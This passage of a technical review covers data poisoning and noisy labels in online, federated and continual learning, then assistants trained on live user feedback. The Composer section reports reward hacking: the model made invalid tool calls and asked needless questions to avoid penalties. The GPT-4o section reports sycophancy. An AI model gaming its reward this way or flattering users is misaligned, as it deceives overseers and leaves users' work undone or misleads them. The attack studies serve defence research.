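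These figures come from a simulation of federated learning, in which the attacker altered the model updates sent by devices. In a simulation of ordinary online learning, the attacker altered the pictures and left every label correct. The final update lowered accuracy by at most about 12 points, for example from 81.3% to 69.4%. When the attacker could alter only a tenth of each batch, accuracy fell by about 6 points. In all these tests the attacker had full access to the model as it learned.

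The table shows how gradient clipping affected accuracy in the federated simulation.

| Limit on gradient size | After an ordinary poisoned batch | After the delayed attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 21.7% |
| 10 | 72.1% | 27.7% |
| 1 | 83.4% | 69.5% |
| 0.1 | 83.7% | 81.0% |

Without a limit on gradient size, a stronger ordinary batch reduced accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing, so an attacker does not need a delayed attack to ruin an unprotected model. The delayed attack's advantage is that it can do damage even with small gradients. The strictest limit prevented nearly all of the damage, but clipping also slows normal training. With a limit of 0.1, a gradient of size 10 produces an update 100 times smaller than it would without clipping.

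Pang and colleagues also tested four outlier detectors, which were worse at recognising pictures from the delayed attack than at recognising ordinary poisoned pictures. One detector compares each picture with 10,000 stored examples, and storing them would take about 31 MB even for pictures this small.

Testing a trial copy on trusted data would probably have prevented the final collapse, because the program would have measured the 27.66% before installing the update. But the model already in use would still have been fragile, and the check might have kept rejecting clean batches. To repair the model, the operator would need a copy from before the 1,000 manipulated updates.

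### Comparing a model with an earlier copy

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, look for signs of this attack by giving each new picture to both the current model and one saved earlier, and measuring how much their predicted probabilities differ. Poisoned pictures tend to produce a larger difference than clean ones because the attacker designs them for the current model. If the difference is above a threshold, the method adjusts the picture slightly to reduce its loss before training on it. This requires memory for a second model and at least one extra prediction per picture.

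The table shows the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a model that started at 86.3%. Adversarial training here means adjusting every picture, whether or not it looks suspicious.

| Defence | After a clean stream | After poisoning, before the final batch | After the final batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 75.7% | 50.4% |
| Gradient clipping | 86.2% | 79.7% | 75.1% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 80.1% | 75.3% |
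| Comparison with an earlier model | 84.7% | 81.2% | 77.3% |

The comparison method gave the best result under attack, but it lost 9 points. It beat clipping by only 2.2 points under attack and did 1.5 points worse than clipping on a clean stream. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it did 1.6 points better than clipping under attack and 5.2 points worse without an attack. An operator who expected few attacks might therefore prefer clipping.

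These tests also favour clipping because the clean data never drift. A clipped model that barely changed over the 100 clean batches would keep its starting accuracy, as happened on CIFAR-10. If the data drifted, a model that learned so slowly could lose accuracy.

The difference also depends on the age of the saved model. For one type of network, it averaged 0.73 for poisoned pictures and 0.43 for clean ones when the saved model was four epochs old (an epoch is one pass over the training data). At 28 epochs, the averages were 4.02 for poisoned pictures and 0.73 for clean ones. For another type, poisoned pictures mostly had the smaller difference until the saved model was more than 24 epochs old. Genuine data of a new kind can also increase the difference, so the method can't fully separate drift from tampering.

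An attacker who knows about the method can try to keep the difference small. When Zhu and colleagues tested this on an undefended model, the fall caused by the final batch shrank from 30 points to 5 as the attacker tried harder to avoid detection.

### Regret when some feedback is false

Experiments show how a defence performs only against the attacks somebody tried, while theory can cover every attack of a given kind. It usually does so by putting an upper bound on the learner's regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. For example, if a learner combines ten price forecasters and its losses over a year total 130, while the best forecaster's total 100, its regret is 30. If regret grows more slowly than the length of the stream, the learner's average loss approaches the best forecaster's or falls below it.

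Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, consider a learner that gives each of N forecasters a weight of e^(−η × past loss), scaled so that the weights add up to 1. An adversary can change the losses the learner observes, but regret depends on the true ones. The true losses lie between 0 and 1 and come from a distribution that never changes. The best forecaster's average loss is lower than the next best's by Δ. The total corruption C is the sum, over all steps, of the largest change to any forecaster's loss. With η = Δ/2, the expected regret is at most

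4 ln(N)/Δ + 4C

For ten forecasters, Δ = 0.1 and C = 50, this bound is about 292, whether the stream has ten thousand steps or ten million. A version whose learning rate falls as √(ln N/t) at step t has a guarantee of the same form and can be run without knowing Δ or C.

But if the adversary can fully corrupt 1% of all steps, C grows with the stream, and the bound allows an extra loss of 0.04 per step. No algorithm can avoid an extra loss proportional to C. If one of two forecasters is always right and the other is always wrong, the adversary can make them look identical for the first C steps. The learner has to guess during those steps and loses C/2 on average.

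The successful version multiplies the sum of past losses by the current learning rate, so early and late losses count equally. A common alternative multiplies each loss by the rate at the time it arrived. Because the rate falls over time, this gives early corruption more weight, and regret can grow as C/Δ, which is ten times C when Δ is 0.1.

*On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) gives a regret bound that grows only with the square root of C. The two results must rely on different measures of regret, because the example with two forecasters rules out such a bound for regret on the true losses.

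The filter from van Erven and colleagues has a guarantee that holds for outliers of any size. The outliers add regret proportional to their number, so a stream of T examples can contain about √T of them, or 1,000 in a million, without changing the usual √T growth rate of regret. The guarantee allows the distribution to change, but it still compares the learner with one fixed set of parameters.

### Counting mistakes on the true labels

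Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2023), in *Robust Online Classification*, study wrong labels directly. The true labels follow one fixed rule from a known list of M rules. The learner sees labels that chance may have flipped, each with a probability of at most η, and the score counts its mistakes on the true labels. An adversary may choose the inputs. For two classes, an earlier result that they build on limits the expected number of mistakes to

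ln(M)/(1 − 2√(η(1 − η)))

For a list of a million rules, the limit is below 25 mistakes at η = 5%, about 69 at 20% and about 684 at 40%. It does not depend on the length of the stream, so a learner that sees 50,000 wrong labels in a million still makes fewer than 25 mistakes on average.

Wu and colleagues extend this to many other kinds of random noise. They require that, for every input, the possible label frequencies under one true label differ by at least a fixed amount from those under another. An attacker who can flip any label they choose breaks this condition, so the guarantee of a constant limit no longer applies.

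### Why neural networks fall outside the guarantees

A neural network has far too many possible settings for these results to be useful as they stand. With a million parameters of 32 bits each, M is 2 to the power of 32 million. At η = 5%, the formula allows about 39 million mistakes, more than the number of examples in many streams. A learner also could not keep a separate score for every setting.

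Guarantees for gradient methods do not need the list, but they usually require a convex (bowl-shaped) loss. In that case, the gradient at the current parameters limits how much better any other parameters could be on the same example. A neural network's loss is not convex, so its gradient gives no such limit. The delayed attack illustrates a related problem, which is that a small change to the parameters can drastically change a fragile network's predictions, even when clipping limits the size of each update.

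Many results also assume that the parameters stay within a fixed range, which ordinary network training does not enforce. *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization* (Zhang and Cutkosky, 2025) reports that without such a range, even tiny amounts of corruption can cause extremely high regret in existing algorithms. The paper's algorithms reduce the extra regret to an amount proportional to the corruption when the size of the largest uncorrupted gradient is known, but they too require convex losses.

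The guarantee for combining forecasters can still apply if each forecaster is a complete network. An operator with ten saved networks could give each a weight and adjust the weights as labels arrive. The networks would have to stop learning, and the data would have to stay free of drift. The combination would then do nearly as well as the best of the ten, which is useful only if at least one of them is undamaged.

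## Models that learn a sequence of tasks when one task is poisoned

Some data arrive in large blocks instead of a steady stream, as when a supplier delivers labelled pictures of ten new products every month. Continual learning trains one model on a sequence of such blocks, called tasks, usually without keeping all the data from earlier tasks. The model can normally train on each task's data many times, so *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) places continual learning between online and offline learning. One poisoned task can damage what the model learned from the others.

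The main difficulty in continual learning is catastrophic forgetting. When a network that can tell cats from dogs learns to tell lorries from ships, training changes many of the same parameters, and nothing in the new data penalises mistakes about cats and dogs. The order of the tasks also matters. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that applying update A before update B can produce a different network from applying B first.

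### Replay and penalties

One remedy is to mix in old examples from a replay buffer. *LibContinual* (2025) concludes that the results depend closely on the buffer's size and quality.

The other is a penalty for moving far from the previous model. The program minimises

loss on the new task + λ × sum of [importance × (new value − old value)²]

where the sum runs over all the parameters and the importance of each depends on how much earlier tasks relied on it. A large λ preserves more old knowledge but slows new learning. The best-known method of this type is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which stores no past examples.

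If the model is a single number w and the new task's average label is y, the program minimises (w − y)² + H(w − old w)², where H is the strength of the penalty. The minimum is at

w = old w + (y − old w)/(1 + H)

This is the rule for the running price estimate with a learning rate of 1/(1 + H), so H = 9 corresponds to r = 0.1. A strong penalty therefore has the same trade-off as a low learning rate.

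### A wrong label in a buffer of 100

Suppose the buffer holds 100 examples from the first task, and every later update trains on ten new examples and ten random ones from the buffer. The model then trains on each mislabeled example in the buffer about once every ten updates, or about 500 times over 5,000 updates.

Correctly labeled examples in the buffer recur as often as mislabeled ones, so the damage depends on the share of stored labels that are wrong. In a small buffer, that share depends partly on chance. If 5% of all labels are wrong, a random sample of 100 examples will usually include between one and nine wrong labels. If those 100 examples are spread evenly over 50 classes, each class has only two, so a single wrong label can mean that half of a class's examples are mislabeled.

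Reservoir sampling replaces old examples more and more slowly. A wrong label in the buffer after 1,000 arrivals has a 50% chance of still being there after 2,000 and a 10% chance after 10,000.

*SEED* (2026), which presents a method for detecting malware, reports that replay amplifies wrong labels from one task to the next. To reduce this problem, the method waits before storing an example in the replay buffer, which gives antivirus companies time to revise their verdicts. The paper tests delays of one, three and eleven months. The detector can still learn from new malware in the meantime, so delaying storage does less harm than delaying all training would.

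Other methods try to recognise wrong labels. *Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay* (2021) describes itself as the first work on continual learning with noisy labels. Its method does part of its learning from the inputs alone, so wrong labels can't affect that part, and it filters examples before storing them. PuriDivER (Bang and colleagues, 2022) estimates how trustworthy each label is and treats the examples in the buffer accordingly.

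A more recent method, SPHERE, changes which stored examples the program replays. If the model's loss on a stored example rises, the model may be forgetting something true or correctly unlearning a wrong label. SPHERE therefore also considers neighbouring examples. *Reliable Replay through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning* (2026) tested it in a single pass with 0%, 20%, 40% and 60% of labels corrupted at random. SPHERE improved all three replay methods it was added to, on both datasets, under moderate and heavy noise. With cleaner labels, the benefit depended on the replay method. SPHERE can also work inside the earlier method, PuriDivER.

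*ErrorEraser* (2025) also tries to repair the model. It looks for labels that are unlikely given the distribution of the data, then adjusts the model to erase what it learned from them. All these methods must distinguish wrong labels from unusual but correct ones, which is easier when the errors are random than when an attacker chooses the labels.

### Mislabelled pictures of an old task

Liu and Ditzler tested such an attacker. The model learns five tasks in order, and the attacker wants it to forget the first. The attacker adds mislabeled pictures from task 1 to the training data for tasks 4 and 5. This requires some pictures from task 1 but no access to the model.

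The table gives accuracy on task 1 after training. EWC, online EWC and synaptic intelligence all use penalties. Generative replay trains a second network to produce imitations of old pictures instead of storing real ones.

| Method | Pictures | No attack | 1% added | 3% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | Rotated digits | 63.2% | 60.8% | 41.1% |
| Online EWC | Rotated digits | 64.8% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
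| Synaptic intelligence | Rotated digits | 54.5% | 44.7% | 29.5% |
| Generative replay | Rotated digits | 93.3% | 49.6% | 22.4% |
| Generative replay | Digits, two per task | 87.1% | 22.9% | 8.9% |
| Generative replay | House numbers | 71.0% | 35.5% | 20.1% |
| Generative replay | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 78.3% | 76.9% | 71.9% |

Liu and Ditzler conclude that 1% of mislabelled data can greatly reduce accuracy under generative replay. This is true for the digits and house numbers, but for the photographs the drop at 1% is small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy on tasks 4 and 5 hardly changed in most of the tests, so an operator who checked only recent tasks would probably not notice the problem.

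Generative replay may be so vulnerable because the imitation pictures have no stored labels, so the previous model has to label them. Once training on task 4 has made that model mislabel task 1 pictures, the next model can learn those errors during task 5. A buffer of real pictures with correct labels would not have this weakness.

PACOL, the attack the study is named after, keeps every label correct. It alters pictures from the current task very slightly, so that they push the parameters in nearly the same direction as mislabelled pictures from earlier tasks would. It does less damage than mislabelling but is much harder to filter out. On a pair of digits, removing the 5% of examples furthest from their class average caught 98% of the mislabelled pictures but only 8% of the altered ones. On photographs, the same filter caught 58% of the mislabelled pictures and 4.5% of the altered ones.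 The second figure is about what removing 5% at random would catch. A one-class support vector machine using features from the network caught 58% of the altered photographs, but no filter was best in every test.

### One task of blurred pictures

In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who knows much less. The attacker can access the data for one task but can't see the model or the other tasks, and doesn't change the labels. The learner keeps no past examples.

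The attack can be as simple as blurring pictures. In one version, the attacker blurs every picture in the task. In the other, called "bait", the attacker blurs all the pictures in only half of the classes, so the model can tell those classes from the rest by blur instead of content.

The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each, when the attacker poisons the third task. The sequential learner uses Learning without Forgetting, a method that penalises the model for changing the predictions it made on the new pictures before training on them. The last two rows show a model trained on all five tasks together.

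| Training | Third task | Earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence | Clean | 62.3% | 50.2% | 63.9% |
| In sequence | Both classes blurred | 59.1% | 39.9% | 65.4% |
| In sequence | One class blurred | 43.8% | 41.9% | 50.2% |
| Together | Clean | 93.4% | 93.6% | 92.4% |
| Together | One class blurred | 93.8% | 46.2% | 92.7% |

When the model trains on all tasks together, the damage stays within the poisoned task. When it trains on them in sequence, the bait attack lowers performance by 18.5 points on earlier tasks and 13.7 on later ones. Pawlak and colleagues attribute this to the sequential model having no clean pictures of other classes alongside the poisoned ones.

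On CIFAR-100, blurring the whole task did more damage to earlier tasks, while the bait attack again did more to later ones. Raising the penalty's strength from 1 to 10 reduced the bait attack's damage to later tasks from 12.6 points to 7.4 but increased the damage to earlier tasks from 3.1 to 7.1. EWC lost less accuracy overall, but it had less to lose, since its average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 18% without an attack.

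The attacker has to corrupt nearly every picture in the chosen classes, because blurring 80% of them did much less harm than blurring all of them. That would be difficult in a large mixed dataset, but a single supplier might provide all the data for a task. The blurred classes in the CIFAR-100 bait attack made up only 5% of all the training data. Liu and Ditzler's attack needs far fewer pictures, but they have to come from the task the attacker wants the model to forget.

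### Saving a copy before each task

Accuracy on the new task does not reliably reveal the poisoning, because the validation images normally come from the same incoming data and are blurred too.

Pawlak and colleagues propose saving the model before each task and testing for poisoning afterwards. If the test is positive, the program restores the saved copy and skips the task. The test runs the task's images through the network as it was before and after training, and measures how much each layer's average output changed. This change grows faster from layer to layer when the task is poisoned. The threshold comes from a clean task near the start of the sequence.

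The best of five thresholds detected 85% of the tasks with every class blurred and 70% of the bait tasks, and wrongly flagged about 2% of clean tasks. In a sequence of 1,000 tasks with 80 bait tasks, this threshold would catch 56 of the bait tasks and reject about 20 clean ones. The operator has to be sure that the task used to set the threshold is clean.

Restoring the parameters may not remove all of the poisoned task's influence, because many update methods also keep running averages of past gradients. At a common decay rate of 0.999 per update, a past gradient's weight in these averages takes about 690 updates to halve, according to Sevetlidis and Pavlidis's formula. The program should therefore restore or reset the averages too.

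A buffer of 2,000 past examples stopped the damage from spreading to other tasks but did not protect the poisoned task. When both classes were blurred, a simple replay method fell from 74.8% to 0% on that task, while the sequential test without a buffer fell from 50.2% to 39.9%. The result also depends on the buffer being clean when the attack begins. Pawlak and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, but it follows from their rule that the attacker poisons only one task.

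### When tampering looks like change

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask which attacks a penalty method can withstand if the attacker may poison several tasks. They classify attacks in three ways:

- Frequency: an attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to the total, and infrequent if it stays below a fixed limit.
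- Size: an attack is unbounded if the average squared change the attacker can make to a task grows at least in proportion to the number of tasks. Otherwise it is bounded.
- Pattern: a shifted attack pushes the data consistently in some direction. A non-shifted attack adds noise that averages to zero.

The goal is convergence, meaning that the model's error approaches zero as the number of tasks grows.

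| Frequency | Size | Pattern | Result for penalty methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee of convergence |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee of convergence |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Converges with task-to-task verification |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Converges faster with a modified penalty |

The first row follows from the model with a single number. Suppose the true value never changes, but the attacker raises every task's label by D. Each update multiplies the distance between the model and the false value by 1 − r, where r can differ from task to task. Whatever penalties are chosen, either the product of these factors approaches zero and the model converges to the false value, or it doesn't and the model keeps some of its starting error even without an attack.

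The data in this proof are the same as the learner would receive if the true value were higher by D, so no method could tell the two cases apart without outside information, such as a trusted reference label. But the proof assumes that every task is poisoned. If the attacker shifts a random 10% of tasks, a fixed schedule of penalties leaves an average error of 0.1D, even though the other 90% still contain evidence of the true value. The result does not give the minimum share of poisoned tasks at which that evidence becomes useless.

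Zero-mean noise does harm for a different reason. Averaging over T tasks divides the variance of independent noise by T, so if the attacker can increase the noise variance in proportion to T, the variance of the average does not shrink as T grows.

### Comparing two tasks at a time

If only a few tasks are poisoned, the program can try to find them, but an update of the same size can come from false data or from correct data repairing a corrupted estimate. In the price example with r = 0.1, a fall of 10p could come from a correct receipt of £4 lowering a corrupted estimate of £5, or from a false receipt of £3 lowering a correct estimate of £4.

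Hu and Duan's task-to-task verification combines the last two updates so that the influence of the older model cancels out. For a single number, the score is

|latest update − (1 − r) × previous update| / r

which equals the difference between the last two labels. Two correct receipts of £4 move a corrupted estimate of £5 down by 10p and then 9p, giving a score of zero. If the estimate is correct and a false £3 follows a true £4, the updates are zero and −10p, and the score is £1. For larger models, the learning rates become matrices that describe how strongly each task affects each combination of parameters.

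If the score is unusually high, the program returns to the model from before both tasks, because it can't tell which one was poisoned. An isolated attack therefore also makes the program discard what the model learned from a clean task. A real jump in price would produce the same score as a false receipt, and two consecutive receipts with the same error would produce a score of zero.

The guarantee applies to linear models when the true rule never changes, only labels are poisoned, and the tasks contain enough information about every parameter. To avoid false alarms throughout a sequence of T tasks, the threshold has to rise with √T. An undetected attack can be about as large as √T, but each task has a weight of only about 1/T in the final model. K undetected attacks can therefore move the model by about K/√T, so the squared error shrinks as K²/T. However, like the mean of all past prices,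 such a model would barely respond to a real change late in the sequence.

The full method stores matrices whose size grows with the square of the number of parameters. For a million parameters, they would take about 12 terabytes at four bytes per number. Keeping only their diagonals reduces the total to about 20 MB.

Hu and Duan tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each split into 100 tasks of 500 images, with ten randomly chosen tasks poisoned. The method flagged any score more than 2.5 times the average of the previous five. It detected every attack on both datasets, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed close to that of an unattacked model. EWC and a replay method learned more slowly under attack, although their accuracy on CIFAR-100 showed no obvious sign of tampering.

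The CIFAR-100 test differed from the theory because the attacker changed the inputs instead of the labels, adding 10 to each of the 768 numbers that described a picture. A simple check on the size of the inputs might have caught such a large and uniform change. These tests also don't show how the method would treat a sudden, genuine shift between tasks.

### Noise in every task

When nearly every task is poisoned, rejecting suspicious tasks would leave little to learn from. Hu and Duan's other defence accepts every task and changes the penalty. It assumes that the attacks are bounded and that their noise averages to zero.

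Such an attacker does the most harm by targeting parameters that the data determine poorly. For example, if an input is always about 0.1, an error of 1 in the label can change the fitted coefficient by 10. If the input is about 10, the same error changes it by only 0.1. The defence strengthens the penalty on the most exposed combinations of parameters until the attacker gains equally from attacking any of them. The stronger penalty also makes the model learn real information about those combinations more slowly.

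The bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/T with or without this defence, but the defence makes it smaller. The proof covers a special case in which the same combinations need protection throughout. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the defence sped up learning and reduced the loss of accuracy when the attacker could add noise to every task.

Replay beat EWC in the experiment with ten poisoned tasks because its buffer supplied clean examples, but it did much worse than the penalty methods in the experiment with noise in every task. Hu and Duan attribute the worse result to replay's lack of a penalty, but the buffer had probably also filled with poisoned examples.

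### Bias when every label is correct

A model trained only on correct labels can also behave as if some of them were wrong. Li and Hiratani (2026), in *Implicit Target Shift in Online Learning*, study kernel regression, which predicts from the similarity between examples. They prove that training in one sequential pass produces the same model as offline training on altered labels.

Suppose example A has the label 1, example B has the label 0, and their similarity is 0.8 on a scale where identical examples score 1. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a standard offline penalty of 1, training on A and then B gives the same model as offline training with A labelled 0.84 instead of 1. Training on B and then A gives the same model as offline training with B labelled 0.4 instead of 0. Each new example changes the effective labels of similar earlier ones, and the change is larger when the model's prediction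 for the new example is further off.

An operator who finds such a bias might therefore look for corrupted labels that don't exist. The proposed correction changes the labels to cancel the bias. In this example, training on A with a label of 1.19 and then on B with its true label gives exactly the offline model.

The exact correction requires knowing all future examples, so Li and Hiratani also developed a version that uses only past and current ones. They applied it to neural networks, where the proof no longer holds exactly. The table gives final accuracy when the program could store 10% of the training examples. CORe50 contains pictures of 50 objects.

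| Method | CIFAR-10, five tasks | CORe50, nine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sequential training | 57.2% | 13.6% |
| Corrected labels, without replay | 64.6% | 22.5% |
| Ordinary replay | 69.5% | 28.3% |
| Replay of the model's past predictions | 66.6% | 12.0% |
| The same, with corrected labels instead of predictions | 67.6% | 32.0% |

The correction worked better than ordinary sequential training but not as well as replaying stored examples, which a program can do if it has to store examples anyway. Without replay, the correction needs half as many network updates, which could help a small device if a server calculates the labels. The correction gave no clear benefit in a single pass through CIFAR-10 pictures in random order. Li and Hiratani present it as a proof of principle, not a replacement for the best existing methods.

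The experiments used only correct labels. The correction calculates each new label partly from stored ones, so a wrong stored label could distort the labels of similar examples that arrive later, even if the program never replays it.

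## Assistants updated from user feedback

Companies that run AI assistants can train the underlying language models on users' reactions. Developers normally train these models on stored text and on practice tasks that a program can score. Neither shows how a real user would react to a particular answer, and reactions to an old version of the model may reveal little about a new version's mistakes. The aim of streaming is to learn from real users' reactions to the model's current behaviour. Memory is not the reason, since these companies can usually store their conversations.

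### From a reaction to a reward

A spam label states the right answer, but a user's reaction usually applies only to the answer the user saw and does not show what a better one would have been. Developers therefore convert the reaction into a reward, a number that is higher for better reactions, and use reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer with some randomness, the user reacts, and the program makes this update:

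new parameters = old parameters + learning rate × reward × gradient of the log-probability of that answer

A positive reward makes the answer more likely next time, and a negative reward makes it less likely.

The user's reaction may be an accepted suggestion, a thumbs-up or a complaint in the next message, and each is a noisy label for the quality of the answer. A programmer may accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later. A follow-up question may be a complaint or a sign that the user wants to know more. Most users give no rating, and a missing rating is even harder to interpret than a missing click. Labels from paid annotators are also noisy. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) attributes noise in preference data to difficult judgements, a shortage of experts and systematic differences between annotators.

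### Cursor Tab and when to suggest nothing

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor trained the model behind Tab in 2025 on users' reactions to its suggestions. The service handled over 400 million requests a day.

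They wanted the model to show a suggestion only if the user was likely enough to accept it. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns to show nothing below that level. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and possible jumps to other parts of the code.

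Wrong labels shift this threshold. If programmers later delete a fifth of the suggestions they accept, a suggestion at the 25% threshold is useful only 20% of the time, and the model shows too many. Random errors have a similar effect. If 10% of the accept and reject records are flipped, a suggestion that users accept 19% of the time appears to be accepted 25% of the time.

The update also requires fresh data, because the reward is used to estimate how to improve the model that produced the suggestion. After each update, Cursor therefore had to release the new version and collect reactions to it. One cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

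The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If that 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. For example, if users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 25 of 79, and rejections would fall from 75 to 54. The benefit was mainly fewer interruptions, and the comparison does not show how much of that benefit came from updating frequently.

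### Composer, with a new version every five hours

Composer, Cursor's model for larger jobs, reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Cursor trains it mostly on simulated tasks. In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) described an additional training stage that uses real user sessions, because a programmer is much harder to simulate than a computer.

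In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, converts the users' reactions into rewards, and updates the model's parameters. Before release, Cursor tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that it has not become significantly worse. The process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time by 10.3%. Whether an edit survives is a better label than whether the user accepted it, because it accounts for accepted edits that the user later removed. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues do not give the number of users or a margin of error.

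They found that training needed large batches because the rewards were noisy. Suppose one way of working satisfies users 51% of the time and another 50%, and each task gets one yes-or-no reaction. It would take about 45,000 tasks done each way for the difference to reach three standard errors.

Part of the noise comes from having only one attempt at each task. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview about the next version, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks explained that a simulation can run the same task 16 or 128 times. The program can then compare the attempts. With a real user, the model gets only one attempt, so a low reward may only mean that the task was hard. A bad attempt also wastes a real user's time.

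Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said in the same interview that live training was still inefficient and left processors idle for long periods. The model also has to be good before live training starts, because people would not use a bad one and so would give no feedback. Live training therefore refines a model that has already learned most of its skills.

Large batches reduce random errors but do not correct a systematic fault in the reward. A stored log is also less useful for repairs than it would be for an advertising model, where last month's clicks still give information about the ad. A reaction to an old version of an assistant may concern an answer that the new version would never give. Jackson and colleagues add that training on an older version's data makes it easier to push a behaviour beyond the point where it helps.

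### Broken tool calls and endless questions

Two faults in the reward taught Composer to avoid bad rewards without doing better work, a problem known as reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to open files or run programs. The training program originally discarded examples with an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

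Discarding examples can affect what a model learns, even though a discarded example produces no update, because the model still updates on the examples that remain. Suppose valid attempts at hard tasks have an average reward of −0.6, and 1% of attempts contain a broken call and are discarded. Each update makes valid attempts less likely, and since the probabilities must add up to 1, broken calls become more likely. In a model with a single coefficient and a learning rate of 0.1, broken calls would make up half of all attempts after about 1,800 hard tasks.

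Cursor corrected this by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the illustration, a reward of −1 for each broken call would make them rarer again, because −1 is worse than the −0.6 for trying.

The second fault was that Composer could avoid any penalty for bad code by asking the user a question instead of making a risky edit, because part of the reward depended on the code it wrote. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but however many Composer asked, the reward never made asking another one the worse choice. The share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor was monitoring that share, noticed the drop and changed the reward.

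Tab's reward also gives zero for making no suggestion, but this is deliberate, because a missing suggestion does the programmer little harm. By contrast, a coding agent that keeps asking questions leaves the work undone.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training because real users notice poor work. This helps only if their dissatisfaction affects the reward. A user might well have objected to a broken tool call, but the program had discarded that example, so the objection could not change the reward.

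Individual mistakes are also harder to correct in longer sessions, because one bad tool call among hundreds barely changes the reward for the whole session, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, which describes a model released in May 2026. The training program inserted a short hint where the mistake occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and trained the model to respond without the hint as it would have with it. This gave the model feedback on that step instead of on the whole session.

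Tests before release can also be flawed. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* acknowledges that its next model, Grok 4.5, had an advantage on CursorBench because the training data accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's code. The training data also contained trillions of tokens from Cursor, including users' interactions with their code, but the announcement does not mention live updates.

Since these reports, SpaceX has completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. Bonifacic (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, that the product is now called Grok Build.

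### The over-agreeable GPT-4o update

OpenAI updated ChatGPT much less often, but user ratings still helped make one version sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users excessively. This version of GPT-4o, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory of past conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because they can favour agreeable answers, but OpenAI did not present them as the only cause.

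A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while the ratings score the flattering answer 0.6 higher. If the ratings have a weight of w and the main reward 1 − w, the flattering answer wins once w exceeds 25%. At 20% the frank answer still wins. (These numbers are only an illustration, since OpenAI has not published its weights.)

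OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. The offline test results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a live trial, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

The live trial was a weak check on this fault. OpenAI's live trials use thumbs ratings as one measure, and the new reward used the same kind of ratings. If people rate flattery higher, the bias affects both training and testing, much as a wrong label does in test-then-train evaluation.

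OpenAI monitored the release for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The rollback worked because OpenAI still had a good earlier model, though some users had the faulty version for several days. At Cursor's fastest pace, a fault that took three days to notice could have carried over into 14 more versions.

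OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when live trials looked good. It also planned to give expert testers' judgement more weight.

### What a "love" reaction measures

Meta measured this kind of trade-off directly in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model on the heart-shaped "love" reactions that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. They chose this reaction partly because it was the signal most strongly associated with users returning in their second week, ahead of thumbs-up ratings.

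They first trained a separate reward model to predict whether a message would receive a love reaction. Its training data contained a million examples, with the share that had love reactions raised to 10%. The rest counted as negatives. The reward model was good at comparing whole chatbots. Across ten versions, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in love reactions in live tests.

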